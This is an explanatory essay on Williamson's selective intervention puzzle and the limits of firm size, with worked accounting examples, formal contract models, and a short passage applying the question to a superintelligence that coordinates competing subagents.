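# Williamson's selective intervention puzzle and whether one agent can contain a market

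## Why one large firm does not do everything

The selective intervention puzzle is a problem in the economics of organisation, which studies why people arrange some work through markets and other work inside firms. Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize for his work on that question, gave the puzzle its usual form in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Under a policy of selective intervention, a large firm would buy a small one, leave it to run as before, and overrule its managers only where doing so brings a net gain. If firms could do this, no purchase would ever leave the combined business worse off, and one firm could go on absorbing others until it did everything. No firm has come close, so something must go wrong when an owner moves a market inside an organisation. Economists have argued for four decades about what it is.

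### Coase's question and Knight's

The problem predates Williamson's version. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, began with the textbook picture of an economy in which price changes move workers and materials to wherever they earn most. He observed that this picture does not hold inside a firm, where a workman changes departments because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. He therefore asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate production so well.

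Coase argued that firms exist because they save some of the costs of using the price mechanism. Buyers in a market have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A buyer who wants a service over a long period often cannot specify at the start what he will need, so it suits him to hire someone under a single contract that sets only the limits of the buyer's authority, and to settle the details later. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of arranging an exchange and policing it afterwards.

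That answer raises the opposite question, which Coase also asked: "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He offered three possible reasons. Organising one more transaction may cost more as the firm grows. The entrepreneur may make more mistakes about where people and equipment are most useful. And a large firm may have to pay more for managers, since many people would rather run their own small business than head a department. The firm stops growing where organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or organising it in another firm. The logic is hard to fault, but Crémer (2010), in *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, complains that Coase gave very little guidance on how to evaluate the costs and benefits at that boundary.

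Frank Knight, an economist at Chicago, had put the difficulty more sharply in a 1933 preface that Coase quotes. A firm that takes over its rivals can hope for monopoly profits, which gives every firm "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion". For competition to survive, some equally powerful force must make firms less efficient as they grow. Knight thought theory could explain little about that force, and that how a firm's size affects its efficiency depends largely on personality and historical accident.

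### Why specific assets favour common ownership

Transaction cost economics, the field Williamson built on Coase's paper, studies why some exchanges take place in markets and others inside firms by comparing the costs of arranging and policing them in each setting. It starts from two assumptions about people. Bounded rationality means they try to act sensibly but have limited foresight and attention, so their contracts for complicated dealings always have gaps. Opportunism is, in Williamson's phrase, "self-interest seeking with guile". It includes lying and cheating, but more often it means shading the truth or leaving something out.

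Most of the subject depends on two assumptions, that people have limited foresight and that they may act with guile. If either were false, they would not need a firm. People with unlimited foresight could write one contract that provided for every event. People without guile could leave gaps in the contract and sign a general clause promising to disclose all relevant information, maximise their joint profit, and split the proceeds in an agreed ratio.

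The damage opportunism can do depends on asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to move it from the current trading partner to another use. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives a numerical example. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The printer just breaks even, because operating costs are $1,500 a day and paying off the press takes another $4,000. Once installed, the press would earn only $1,000 a day after operating costs if the printer moved it elsewhere, and the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can now claim that business is bad and push the price down almost to $3,500, and the printer will still do better by accepting than by refusing. The publisher can capture about $2,000 a day this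 way, or about $3,000 if there were no second publisher.

The printer can also threaten the newspaper, which would lose much more than a day's rent if it suddenly lost its press. Because both sides foresee these threats, they may invest less in equipment that ties them to each other, or pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want. If one owner holds both the press and the newspaper, neither manager gains by demanding better terms from the other on the owner's behalf.

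Crémer likes to use another example, from the oil industry, in his classes. Suppose several wells can send their oil to the refineries only through one pipeline, which someone else owns. Once everything is built, the pipeline's owner can pay the well owners little more than the cost of extraction and charge the refineries as much as their next-best supply would cost. Few people would drill or build on those terms, so Klein and colleagues expected the well owners and refiners to own the pipeline together. A well on the coast, by contrast, can load its oil into tankers. Because the well can use other tankers and the tankers can serve other wells, none of the parties can impose such terms on the others. Crémer reports that 90 per cent of his graduate students see that common ownership suits the pipeline better than the tankers.

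As evidence for this intuition, Klein and colleagues cited a 1977 study that found a very high correlation between a company's crude oil production and its share of pipeline ownership. Natural gas fit less well, because gas pipelines seem to carry the same hazard but many had independent owners. Klein and colleagues could only suggest that closer regulation of gas prices had removed the hazard.

### What common ownership is supposed to cost

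These are all reasons for firms to merge, but they don't explain why firms stop merging. Klein and colleagues assumed that the costs of running an activity inside a firm do not rise or fall systematically with asset specificity, and they did not try to explain what those costs were. Williamson looked for them in incentives. Under high-powered incentives, a person or unit keeps most of the gains and bears most of the losses from its own effort, as the owner of a small supplier does. Low-powered incentives, such as a salary, change little with results.

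Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, express the difference as a payment rule. The buyer pays F + (1 − s)c, where F is a fixed sum, c is the supplier's production costs, and s is the share of those costs that the supplier bears, between 0 and 1. After covering its costs, the supplier is left with F − sc. When s is 1, the contract has a fixed price and the supplier keeps every dollar it saves. When s is 0, the buyer reimburses all costs, so the supplier earns F no matter how much it spends.

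Weak incentives make a firm easier to coordinate. A department that does not keep its own profits has little reason to resist an order that would reduce them, and Tadelis and Williamson treat this as a deliberate feature of firms. Easier coordination is worth the loss of effort when two stages of production depend heavily on each other. But if any supplier would do, the firm loses effort and gains nothing in return, so buying on the market is cheaper.

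That account explains why only some firms merge, provided that a merged firm has to give up the high-powered incentives. It is unclear why it would have to, since the new owner could leave the supplier's rewards as they were.

### The puzzle

Suppose that a manufacturer buys the company that supplies it. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The new owner tells both units to carry on exactly as they did when they were separate firms. Their joint profit is what it was before.
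2. The owner watches for occasions on which coordinating the two would raise that joint profit by more than the cost of stepping in, and overrides the managers on those occasions only.
3. The merged firm therefore never does worse than the two separate firms, and sometimes it does better.
4. The same reasoning applies to the merged firm and the next one it might buy, and so on until a single firm does everything.

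In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) calls the first step replication and only the second selective intervention. The gains from the second step can be small. Crémer's examples are a shared stationery supplier and a shared car park.

Let A be the joint profit when the two units act independently in some given circumstances, and B the joint profit, net of the cost of intervening, when the owner coordinates them. The merged firm can earn whichever is larger, so its average profit should be no lower than the average of A. The arithmetic is correct, so any mistake in the argument must lie in the premise that A stays the same once somebody has the power to intervene.

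One objection to a firm buying its supplier is that the supplier might lose economies of scale if it no longer had many customers to spread its costs over. Williamson answers that the owner can tell the supplier to keep serving the whole market. He concedes that the owner's rivals may not want to order from a competitor's subsidiary, but adds that the owner could solve this by buying them.

### Why the earlier answers fail

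Economists had explanations for the limits of firms before 1985. Knight argued in 1921 that nobody could manage a business of indefinite size unless uncertainty were entirely absent, because more uncertainty means more decisions, and one person can handle only so many. Williamson replied that a merger adds no uncertainty and probably removes some, since two former rivals no longer have to guess each other's next move. The merged firm also doesn't have to send decisions up to top management, because lower managers can keep making the ones they made best before.

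An entrepreneur who leaves a new division alone need not spend more on organising it or make more mistakes in directing it, which answers two of Coase's reasons for limits on firm size. His remark that some people prefer to be their own masters is harder to dismiss, because the former owner of a supplier becomes an employee even if the new owner rarely intervenes. Coase left open how much this mattered.

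Williamson was as critical of his own earlier work, a 1967 model of what he called control loss, which borrowed from experiments by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett. Bartlett had people pass descriptions and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. He found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings and that opinions often came out reversed, though the people in the chain were mostly satisfied that they had kept everything important. In Bartlett's illustration of the effect, eighteen people redrew a sketch of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat.

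A manager can deal directly with only a few subordinates, so a growing firm must add layers, and each layer adds a link to Bartlett's chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each manager directs five people and that nine-tenths of a message survives each step. Six steps below the top there is room for more than 15,000 workers, but only about 53 per cent of the head office's message reaches them. Reports travelling upwards lose content in the same way. Eventually these losses outweigh what the firm gains by being larger.

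The model is a persuasive description of a firm that runs everything from the top, but by 1985 Williamson had seen that it describes no other sort of firm. In the model, all information relevant to decisions goes up to the head office and all orders come back down. Under selective intervention, a division's managers can settle its ordinary business among themselves, as they did before the sale, without involving the owner. Williamson finds the same gap in Edith Penrose's argument that firms can grow only so fast, in the work of Edward Prescott and Michael Visscher on organisation capital, and in a model by John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom of the delays that hierarchies cause. Each describes a real cost of running a large organisation but does not show why the owner could not avoid it by leaving the parts alone.

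If the head office has poor information about when stepping in would help, it will miss opportunities, but that only brings the merged firm back to the level of two separate firms. The merged firm does worse only if the head office steps in when it should have stayed out, and a badly informed owner who knew the limits of his information would stay out. The control-loss argument therefore needs a further reason why owners meddle.

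### Copying a market and leaving it alone

Crémer distinguishes two questions that writers on the puzzle have asked. The first is whether the merged firm can copy the market outcome at all, even if the owner never intervenes. He finds this question in a 1990 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who took Williamson's point to be that a centrally managed organisation cannot reproduce the incentives of a market. The second, which he finds in work by Nicolai Foss and Scott Masten, is whether an owner who could copy the market outcome would be able to intervene only occasionally and lightly. Crémer says that, for brevity, he will not always keep the two questions separate.

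Meddling by the owner and failure to copy an independent firm's incentives are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. An owner might cure meddling by binding himself not to interfere. That may not be enough to copy the incentives, because a manager who works with somebody else's machines, for a reward that somebody else calculates, may behave differently from a proprietor even if the owner never interferes. Evidence that head offices interfere too much therefore doesn't settle whether a merged firm can copy those incentives. Williamson's own answer, that the merger rests on several promises that nothing enforces, applies to both problems.

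### A market inside one AI

The same argument applies to a unified superintelligence, meaning one AI system, possibly running as many copies, that far exceeds human ability and has final authority over all its parts. Such a system could set its subagents, the parts or copies of itself that pursue tasks and make their own choices, to compete as independent firms do, and overrule them only for a net gain. If this worked, the system would have everything a market provides, and more. Researchers have begun to ask related forms of Coase's question about AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks it about firms that deploy AI agents, and suggests that such firms may tend to grow because they can copy what one agent learns to all the others. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) asks why a designer should not make every parameter of an AI system a competitor in an internal market, and answers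 that running the competition would take too much computation. Neither answer settles whether the system could leave its subagents alone, or whether they would really compete if it did. Williamson remarked in 1985 that robots are obedient without any social conditioning, though only "within a limited range of responsiveness". If selective intervention fails in firms because of opportunism, a system whose parts had none might escape the problem. But if it fails because the owner has the power to overrule, the problem might remain, since the superintelligence would have that power in full.

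## Williamson's answer, step by step

Williamson answers the puzzle in chapter 6 of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. He imagines a buyer who takes over an owner-managed supplier and tries to preserve the supplier's incentive to work hard while gaining the right to intervene. The two sides agree on four rules.

1. They fix a price for the supplier's assets.
2. They fix a formula for the transfer price, which is what the buyer will pay the new supply division for its product.
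3. The supply division keeps its net revenue: its sales less operating costs, charges for maintenance and depreciation, and other expenses such as research. The former owner stays on as manager, with the same high-powered incentives as before.
4. The division carries on as usual, except that its manager must accept any change the buyer orders for their collective gain. If he refuses, the buyer can dismiss him.

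The fourth rule works only if the buyer can replace the manager. If the value of the business lies in what its staff know, buying the machines gives the buyer no new power, because the staff can bargain as hard as before. Williamson therefore assumes that only the machines are specialised to the buyer's needs.

An invented account helps show where the rules break down. The division makes 10,000 parts a year and sells them to the buyer at $100 each. The first column shows a normal year under the four rules. All figures are in thousands of dollars.

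| | Normal year | Manager neglects machines | Owner squeezes division | New process, division keeps gain | New process, others take shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to the buyer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 1,000 | 920 |
| Wages and materials | 600 | 570 | 600 | 440 | 440 |
| Maintenance | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Depreciation charge | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Head-office charge | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
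| Research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **Division's profit** | **200** | **290** | **80** | **300** | **190** |

### Machines that belong to someone else

After the sale, the former owner has been paid for the machines and still collects the division's profit each year. In the second column, he puts off $60,000 of maintenance and saves $30,000 in wages by running the machines harder, so his profit rises from $200,000 to $290,000. Suppose the machines lose an extra $150,000 in value as a result. If he still owned them, he would bear that loss and end up $60,000 worse off. Since he has sold them, the buyer bears the loss and may not find out about it until another manager has taken over.

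The buyer can set maintenance rules and send inspectors, but this adds an expense that was unnecessary when the supplier maintained his own machines. The manager might also hold back to protect his reputation, though Williamson doubts that this would stop everyone if the gains were large and the buyer could not recover them.

*Transaction cost economics and the firm*, a chapter in a textbook by David Kreps, illustrates the same problem with a craftsman and a lathe. If the new owner pays the craftsman by the piece, he has good reason to make parts but little reason to look after the lathe. She could also reward him for keeping it in good condition, but then somebody has to inspect it, and the two of them must bear the cost of the inspection.

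### An owner who keeps the books

The supplier is at risk too. If the buyer promises him large profits after the merger, he may accept a low price for his assets and then lose his job. He can ask for a guarantee of employment, but that would not protect his profit. In the third column, the owner cuts the transfer price from $100 to $92 and raises the charge for head-office services from $20,000 to $60,000. The division's profit falls from $200,000 to $80,000, although its staff have done the same work.

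An independent supplier could have refused the $92 and put his machines to some other use, even at a loss, and the buyer would have had to take that threat seriously. The division's manager no longer owns the machines, so he cannot make the same threat, and if he objects, the owner can reassign him. When the part is standard, he can at least point to its market price. But no market sets the division's proper share of head-office costs, even for a standard part. Williamson thinks settling such disputes in court would be costly and very imperfect.

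The squeeze doesn't itself reduce joint profit, since it only moves $120,000 from the division to the buyer. The loss comes when the manager expects the squeeze, because he then has little reason to find savings. Williamson advises a supplier in this position to discount any promise of future profits heavily and hold out for the highest possible price at the sale. That protects the seller, but he then starts work for the buyer with little faith in the reward meant to motivate him.

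### Who gets the reward for a new idea

Suppose next that the buying division proposes a new production process. The supply division spends $60,000 developing it and saves $160,000 on wages and materials, so joint profit rises by $100,000. Under the third rule, the supply division should keep the whole gain, as in the fourth column. Williamson gives two reasons why it probably will not.

Both divisions can claim credit for the savings. An independent supplier could ignore a customer who asked for a "fair share", but inside the firm, the buying division's managers can take their claim to a head office with the power to grant it. Their claim has some merit, since they suggested the process, and a large gap in pay between the two divisions would cause resentment. Suppose the head office awards them half of the $160,000 through a lower transfer price. After paying $60,000 for the research, the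 supply division has gained only $20,000. If the project fails, the supply division can ask the people who proposed it to share the $60,000 loss, which an independent supplier would have borne alone.

The head office may also want some of the gain for the owner. In the last column it adds $30,000 to the division's charges, which leaves a profit of $190,000. The division raised the firm's profit by $100,000 but ended up $10,000 worse off than if it had never tried.

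The owner of an independent firm can also cheat its managers by keeping two sets of books, but Williamson argues that a merger gives the owner more opportunity to do so. Even an honest owner may find it very costly to prove that he has not manipulated the accounts, and managers who suspect him will hold back.

Williamson did not claim to know how innovation affects the boundary between firms and markets. He expected that a buyer would usually do best to purchase on the market when rivals can quickly copy a cost saving. The choice is harder when the supplier can keep the saving to itself but achieving it requires equipment built for one buyer. The specialised equipment favours a merger, but the need to reward the supplier counts against one. Williamson expected new forms of organisation, part market and part firm, to appear in such cases.

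### The retreat to salaries

The owner can remedy this by dropping the third rule, paying the manager a salary and auditing his division from time to time. The manager then gains little by wearing out the machines and loses little if the owner manipulates the accounts, but he also gains little by cutting costs. In Williamson's account, the merged firm ends up with low-powered incentives because high-powered ones invite abuse by both the manager and the owner.

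But many suppliers are already run by salaried managers. If a supplier has scattered shareholders and its managers own little of it, it has already lost the incentives of an owner-manager, so a buyer could take it over without causing that loss. Williamson accepts that this brings back the puzzle in a slightly different form, as the question of why one firm does not buy all the companies whose owners have already handed control to salaried managers.

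Williamson starts from the fact that a salary depends partly on results. Managers with good results get better pay at the next review and better jobs later on, and shareholders usually step in before a failing company goes bankrupt. A merger can weaken all three links. Owners tend to watch the results of the whole firm, so they can miss a weak division. The acquiring side's managers are likely to have more say over the accounts, and so over the profits that determine everyone's pay.

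A merger also changes what gets managers promoted. An independent supplier would be expected to promote managers who bargain well with the buyer, but after a merger it helps more to get on with the buyer's managers. Williamson quotes Chester Barnard, an executive who wrote about organisations from experience, on competent people whom firms pass over because they "do not fit". The owner could declare the supply division's managers ineligible for head-office jobs, so that they had no reason to court anyone there. But they might not believe him or might resent the rule, and they could still obstruct other people's promotions.

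Williamson calls these effects more speculative than the earlier ones and probably weaker. They can even be reversed, because a merger opens up new jobs for managers who had no room for promotion in a small company. To explain why firms in general stop growing, he needed costs that a merger would bring regardless of how the supplier had paid its managers.

### Three costs of bureaucracy

Williamson calls the first of these costs the propensity to manage. Part of it is well meant, in that managers think they can handle complicated problems better than they can. The other part is managers using the organisation's resources for their own ends, which becomes more tempting when their pay depends less on results. Overconfidence gives a reason why a badly informed head office would step in when it should stay out, a reason missing from Williamson's earlier control-loss model. His remedy, which he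 compares to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, is to refuse any merger that promises only small gains. He offers little evidence of how strong the tendency is, beyond the opinions of other writers, and he concedes that there are counterexamples.

Forgiveness is the most interesting of the three because each act of forgiveness can be sensible. Suppose the hypothetical division overspends by $50,000. An independent supplier with a fixed-price contract would have to absorb the loss. Inside the firm, the division's manager can explain what happened, and the head office can investigate more closely than an outside customer could. If the explanation is plausible, punishing him won't recover the money and may drive away a good manager. So the head office raises the transfer price to cover the loss.

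Suppose the manager could have prevented the overrun with extra effort that he values at $20,000. If he had to bear the whole $50,000, he would make the effort. If he expects the head office to excuse seven overruns in ten, his expected loss is only $15,000, and he won't. The firm then loses $50,000 that he could have saved with $20,000 worth of effort. The head office may have been right to excuse him each time, given what it could find out, but his expectation of being excused made the overrun likely.

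This example works only if the head office sometimes cannot tell avoidable overruns from unavoidable ones. If it always could, it would excuse only the unavoidable ones, and the manager would have no reason to slacken. This seems to conflict with Williamson's view that firms are better than markets at finding out what went wrong. He answers that people inside a firm expect due process. When a customer drops a supplier at the first sign of trouble, people may put the loss down to bad luck. But they treat a head office's decision as a judgement on the manager, so the head office needs strong evidence before it imposes a severe penalty. Some managers take advantage of this by doing the minimum.

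Williamson adds that leniency spreads from cases where it is worthwhile to cases where it is not. Replacing a unit that runs highly specialised machines is expensive, so it makes sense for the firm to work through the unit's difficulties. A unit that makes standard parts is easy to replace, but giving second chances only to the specialised unit would seem unfair to staff, so the firm gives them to both.

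The chapter in *Transaction cost economics and the firm* suggests that the social ties that lead a boss to forgive a subordinate may also lead the subordinate to put the boss's interests ahead of his own. If so, forgiveness could increase effort on balance. Williamson shows only how forgiveness can weaken incentives, and one would need evidence from real firms to know which effect is larger.

The last of the three is logrolling. Managers who deal with one another every day tend to trade favours, which helps when their divisions depend on each other but can also lead them to approve each other's bad projects. Williamson's clearest example concerns the renewal of old equipment. In the invented division, wages, materials and maintenance come to $68 a part, and depreciation brings the cost to $78. If an outside firm offers the part at $75, it makes sense to go on using the existing machines,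 but not to replace them all when they wear out. However, machines rarely wear out together. If one of the line's five machines fails, replacing it keeps the other four in use, so a request for a new one looks reasonable. Managers who want to keep their jobs will ask for one machine at a time, and colleagues who expect similar help later will agree. The firm can end up renewing the whole line without anyone having considered whether to keep it.

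Williamson suspected that the main limits on mergers were bureaucratic, but admitted that economists had studied bureaucratic failure much less than market failure. He cited real companies that ran into some of these difficulties, though he called the examples "merely suggestive".

### Why a market cannot copy a firm

Williamson also considered the puzzle in reverse. A merged firm might settle on cost-plus terms, under which the buying division covers the supply division's costs, and use audits to keep those costs tolerable. If this works well, the buyer could presumably offer the same terms to an independent supplier and avoid the merger.

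Williamson sees two reasons why the result would be different. An independent supplier can keep its assets and leave. If the buyer is paying, the supplier has an incentive to buy better machines or train its staff more than the work requires, so that it can compete for other customers. The buyer can make the supplier promise to serve no one else, but courts are often reluctant to enforce such promises. By contrast, the head of a firm can order a division not to take outside work.

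The other reason is that audits work better inside a firm. Williamson was replying to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who had argued otherwise in a 1984 draft. The published version, *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), still explicitly assumes that an owner can carry out any audit on a separate company that he could carry out on a subsidiary. A contract can give the buyer the right to inspect the supplier's books, and Grossman and Hart saw no reason why a merger would reveal anything new.

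Williamson replies that an auditor can expect more help from a division's staff than from an independent supplier's. The supplier's employees know that if the auditor disallows their costs, their own company's profits will fall, so they give him as little help as they can. A division's employees depend on the larger firm. If it starts firing people, innocent employees may lose their jobs along with the guilty, so they have good reason to come forward early. Even a dishonest manager who is caught cannot take the division's machines with him.

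The reply is plausible, but it assumes that staff feel more loyalty to the firm than to their own division. Williamson acknowledges in a footnote that sociologists have repeatedly found internal audits corrupt. He argues that this alone proves little, because outside audits may be as bad or worse, but he offers few measurements to show that they are. The advantage must also depend on how the division pays its staff. If they kept its profits, as under the third rule, they would have the same reason as an independent supplier's staff to hide costs from the auditor. Better auditing therefore helps an owner who pays salaries more than one trying to recreate a market.

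Grossman and Hart leave room for Williamson's view in a footnote, where they concede that the right to audit may sometimes come only with ownership and not by contract. The rest of the puzzle does not depend on this question, since in their theory ownership has costs even when a merger reveals no new information.

### What the broken promises prove

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* lists five promises that nobody can enforce without cost:

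- Division managers promise to use the assets with due care.
- Owners promise to reset transfer prices and use their control of the accounts responsibly.
- The firm promises to reward innovation in full.
- It promises that the merger will leave promotion prospects unchanged.
- Managers agree to stay out of office politics.

In his Nobel lecture, Williamson explained that enforcing promises like these would require an arbiter who could learn, at no cost, that the buyer or the supplier had broken his word. It isn't enough for the two of them to know it. A manager may be certain that the owner has overcharged his division and still be unable to prove it to a court.

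In *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, the organisational economist Nicolai Foss (2006) argued that Williamson's main examples, neglected machines and manipulated accounts, show that mergers are costly, but do not directly show that it is costly for an owner to intervene where doing so would help. Foss allowed that the promises about transfer prices, rewards and promotions come closer to showing this, because an owner who intervenes may break them. But he concluded that the "impossibility" of selective intervention was mainly a roundabout way of saying that firms have their own failings, which must be weighed against the hazards of dealing in a market.

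Foss is right that the manager will neglect the machines even if the owner never gives him an order, because the sale has changed who pays for the damage. But an owner who cuts a transfer price, gives half of a division's reward to its colleagues or excuses an overrun is intervening. He did not promise to intervene in these ways, and he would avoid the harmful interventions if he could bind himself to step in only for a net gain. Williamson left that promise out of his 1985 list but included it in his Nobel lecture, where he said that nothing enforces it either.

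Either kind of cost can keep one firm from absorbing all the others. But the two need different remedies, as do meddling and the failure to copy a market's incentives. Binding the owner not to intervene might preserve the division's rewards, but it would not protect the machines. Foss later gave more weight to the owner's conduct, and in *More on Selective Intervention* he treats the inability to make a believable promise not to intervene as central to the problem.

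In 2006, Foss also questioned whether firms really are worse than markets at keeping promises. Managers inside a firm only borrow their powers from the owner, who can take them back. But the comparison seems to assume that courts make people in markets keep their word. Where courts are weak, Foss suggested, firms might do better than markets, and vertical integration should be common. That is a good reason to expect more mergers in such countries, but merging still has a drawback. In the invented example, the independent supplier was protected because he held the machines and could put them to another use without going to court.

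The economist Gregory Dow criticized the theory on different grounds. His 1987 paper, *The function of authority in transaction cost economics*, questioned the role it gives to authority. Williamson credits the owner's authority with ending disputes that self-interested parties would otherwise drag out, but the person giving the orders may be self-interested too. Williamson's four-rule acquisition partly takes this into account, since its owner cheats as readily as its manager. The fourth rule is still open to the objection. It tells the manager to accept changes that bring a collective gain, but if the two sides disagree about what those are, the buying division decides and is free to choose whatever suits it.

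The dispute began over why worker-controlled firms are rare. Dow (2021) recalls in *The labor-managed firm, Oliver Williamson, and me* that Williamson thought the reason was inefficiency, while Dow thought it might be market failures. We can ask the same question about why no single giant firm does everything. Laws against monopoly also limit mergers, though Williamson deliberately set them aside in stating the puzzle. The absence of such a firm is consistent with his list of costs, but it cannot show that those costs are the reason, or which of them matter most.

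Williamson generally answers this kind of criticism with a test he calls remediableness. In the Nobel lecture he presumes an existing form of organisation to be efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that would bring a net gain after the cost of introducing it. A critic can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to the better form are unfair. Dow took up the challenge in 2021 by looking for policies that could bring such gains. The test is a reasonable guard against comparing real firms with imaginary ones, but it only puts the burden of proof on those who want change. An arrangement could pass simply because replacing it would cost too much, even if incentives had nothing to do with how it arose.

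## Formal models of an owner who cannot commit

To put Williamson's verbal argument into mathematics, economists first had to change the standard theory of contracts, because it gave an owner no chance to break a promise. In a typical model of the late 1970s, a principal (an employer, owner or customer) offers a contract that ties an agent's pay to results. The agent accepts or refuses, and then decides how hard to work. The principal pays what the contract prescribes and does nothing more. Under these assumptions the selective intervention puzzle has no solution, since a division's manager would respond to a contract exactly as an independent supplier would.

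Crémer reviewed the main solutions in 2010 and found that they all make the same change by letting the principal keep acting after the parties have signed. The principal may renegotiate, adjust the accounts, listen to complaints or decide whether to rescue a failing project, and the manager works with those later decisions in mind. If ownership changes what the owner can do or will want to do later, the same written contract produces different behaviour in a division than in a separate firm.

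Crémer says he first understood the issue from a 1997 model of auditing by Fahad Khalil. The contract allows the principal to audit the agent's costs but cannot oblige him to do so. If the threat of an audit kept every agent honest, the principal would find nothing by auditing and would not pay for it, so the contract has to give him a reason to audit. This changes how much output the contract should require. In the standard model, the principal asks a high-cost producer for less than the efficient output, so that low-cost producers gain less by posing as high-cost ones. Khalil found that a principal who cannot commit to auditing should instead ask for more than the efficient output.

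### Control over whatever the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart published the first formal solution in 1986. They treat a firm as a collection of assets, and ownership as the right to decide everything about an asset that no contract has assigned to somebody else. If a publisher's contract with a printer does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. Economists call these leftover powers residual rights of control. An owner cannot make an enforceable promise to use them only for a net gain, because the promise would have to list powers that nobody could list in advance.

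Events in the model happen in this order:

1. Two managers agree on who will own which assets. They can contract on nothing else.
2. Each manager invests in the relationship, for example by putting effort into setting up a well-run business. Each can see what the other has done, but neither could prove it to a court.
3. It becomes clear which decisions matter, and each asset's owner gains the right to make them.
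4. The managers can renegotiate before anyone acts. They always settle on the decision that is best for the two of them together, and they split the gain from agreeing equally.

Grossman and Hart give the example of a power station next to a coal mine. The boiler works badly if the coal is impure, but there are too many possible impurities for a contract to cover them all. Suppose the problem later turns out to be ash. If the station owns the mine, the station's manager can order the miners to dig where the coal has little ash. If the mine owns the station, the mine's manager can order the station to modify its boiler. In either case the two managers will bargain and agree on the cheaper remedy, but the one whose firm is the owner gets better terms because he could have imposed the remedy he preferred.

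The loss comes from the managers' investments, not from the decisions made afterwards. Because of the equal split, a manager gives half the weight to what his investment will be worth under the agreement they reach, and half to what it would be worth if the talks failed. The prospect of failure therefore distorts his investment, even though the talks never fail.

A worked example quantifies the loss. The manager of a supply business can exert effort e, which cuts production costs by e and has a personal cost to him of e²/2. The saving depends on the plant being run as he planned.

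As an independent supplier, he controls the plant and keeps the saving whether or not he and the buyer agree on anything further. He chooses e = 1, which maximizes e − e²/2. He saves 1 at a cost of 0.5, so the business creates a net value of 0.5.

After a merger, the buyer controls the plant. If talks broke down, the buyer would run it for his own convenience and the saving would disappear, so the manager has to give up half of the saving to prevent this. The manager now maximises e/2 − e²/2 and chooses an effort of 0.5. That saves 0.5 and costs him 0.125, so the division creates 0.375, which is 0.125 less than before the merger, even though the owner has given no foolish orders. The merger is worthwhile only if coordinating the two businesses brings in more than that loss.

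The buyer's manager invests too, and a merger may strengthen his incentives as much as it weakens the supplier's. Grossman and Hart can therefore explain when firms should merge as well as when they should not. If each business depends mainly on decisions about its own assets, separate ownership comes close to the ideal. If decisions about the assets hardly affect one of the businesses, the other should own both. In insurance, for instance, a company can pay the same commission to an employee and to an independent agent, but the independent agent owns his list of clients, so the company cannot take it over if they fall out.

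Williamson thinks the trouble arises later, once the work has begun. Tadelis and Williamson observe that formal theories concentrate on aligning incentives before that point, while transaction cost economics concentrates on how the parties cope with surprises afterwards. In the 1986 model, bargaining over those surprises costs nothing and always succeeds, so the model excludes the haggling and misjudged interference that Williamson described. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) built a model that is closer to his account in one respect. The parties cannot contract on decisions even after events have made them clear, and the right to make those decisions transfers only with ownership, so a division's manager cannot pay his boss to decide differently.

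### An owner who calculates the reward

Michael Riordan soon objected to Grossman and Hart's definition of a merger. According to Crémer, Riordan's 1990 paper contrasts two arrangements. In one, a company directs the labour and equipment in a production process without owning the equipment. In the other, a company owns a specialised machine but leases it to a supplier who runs his own business. Grossman and Hart would call only the second a merged firm, and Riordan only the first. For Riordan, a merger gives the buyer control over a supplier's internal management, including its performance records.

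In Riordan's model, the owner promises the manager a reward for good results, the manager does the work, and the owner then reports the results that determine the reward. In the simple version Crémer describes, the owner manipulates the report whenever he owes the manager anything. A manager who expects this will treat the promised bonus as worthless. In the worked example, he would make no effort, and the merger would destroy the full 0.5.

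This is a pure case of what Williamson feared about transfer prices and head-office charges. It also adds something to his claim that owners can audit a division better than they can audit a separate company, since the control that gives the owner better information also lets him falsify it. But Riordan's result follows almost directly from his assumption that a merger makes manipulation possible. Grossman and Hart assume only that a merger changes what each side can threaten, and they derive the weaker incentives from the bargaining that follows.

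### Staff who lobby the owner

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, agreed with Riordan that the defining feature of a firm is central authority in place of negotiation. They distinguished two kinds of cost of such authority. Those who hold it may misuse it on their own initiative, as Riordan's owner does. Even if they don't, their subordinates will put time and ingenuity into swaying them, which Milgrom and Roberts call influence activities.

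Suppose two divisions want the same new machine, and the head office intends to give it to the one with the better use for it. Either manager can spend $50,000 of staff time making his case look stronger. If only one does, he gets the machine. If both do, their efforts cancel out and the machine goes where it would have gone anyway, but the firm has lost $100,000. Better intentions at the head office would not prevent this waste, since both managers lobby because it is willing to listen.

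Milgrom and Roberts argue that the head office could not keep to a rule against listening to managers, though such a rule is an obvious remedy. By the time a manager arrives with information, some of it will be relevant, and the staff will already have taken actions that nobody can reverse. Intervening is then in the firm's interest, so the head office will want to do it. The managers know this and start preparing their cases long before.

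Milgrom and Roberts analysed the problem in a 1988 paper. In their model, employees divide their time between productive work and building a case for promotion, and the firm uses that evidence to choose among them. A firm may do better to commit to rigid rules. Promotion by seniority sometimes puts the wrong person in a job, but it leaves little reason to flatter the boss. Milgrom and Roberts count both the wasted time and the bad decisions that such rules cause as costs of influence.

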